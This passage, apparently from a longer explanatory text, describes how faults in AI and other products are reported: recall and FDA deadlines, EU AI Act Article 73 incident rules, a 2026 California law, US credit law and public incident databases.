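A fault in one lender's software may also affect every other lender that bought the same product. Recalls are the strongest way to pass on such a finding, because they oblige a manufacturer to act. In the United States, a carmaker that identifies a safety defect has five working days to notify the road safety regulator. A medical device maker that corrects or withdraws a product to reduce a health risk has ten working days to tell the FDA. A software recall often requires only an update.

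Incident reports can come before anyone knows the cause. Device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies a similar rule to high-risk AI. A supplier must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it informs the authorities, the supplier may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. An engineer who patches the program immediately may destroy evidence needed for the restoring test. Like the right to an explanation, this duty may have little effect until the postponed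 rules on high-risk systems apply.

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act requires their developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition focuses on catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, so it probably covers none of the four company cases above, and it wouldn't cover a wrongly refused loan either. US credit law entitles the applicant to the main reasons for a refusal, but doesn't require the lender to warn other users of the same software.

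Much of what outsiders know about AI faults depends on what companies choose to publish. On 12 September, five days before the full account appeared, Anthropic told customers in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of the faults also affected another model, Opus 3. Shared collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw largely on news reports, which tend to describe the harm but not the cause. An entry that records only that a lender refused the wrong people is of little use to another lender, which would need to know which version of the software was at fault, what input triggers the error and which test reveals it.
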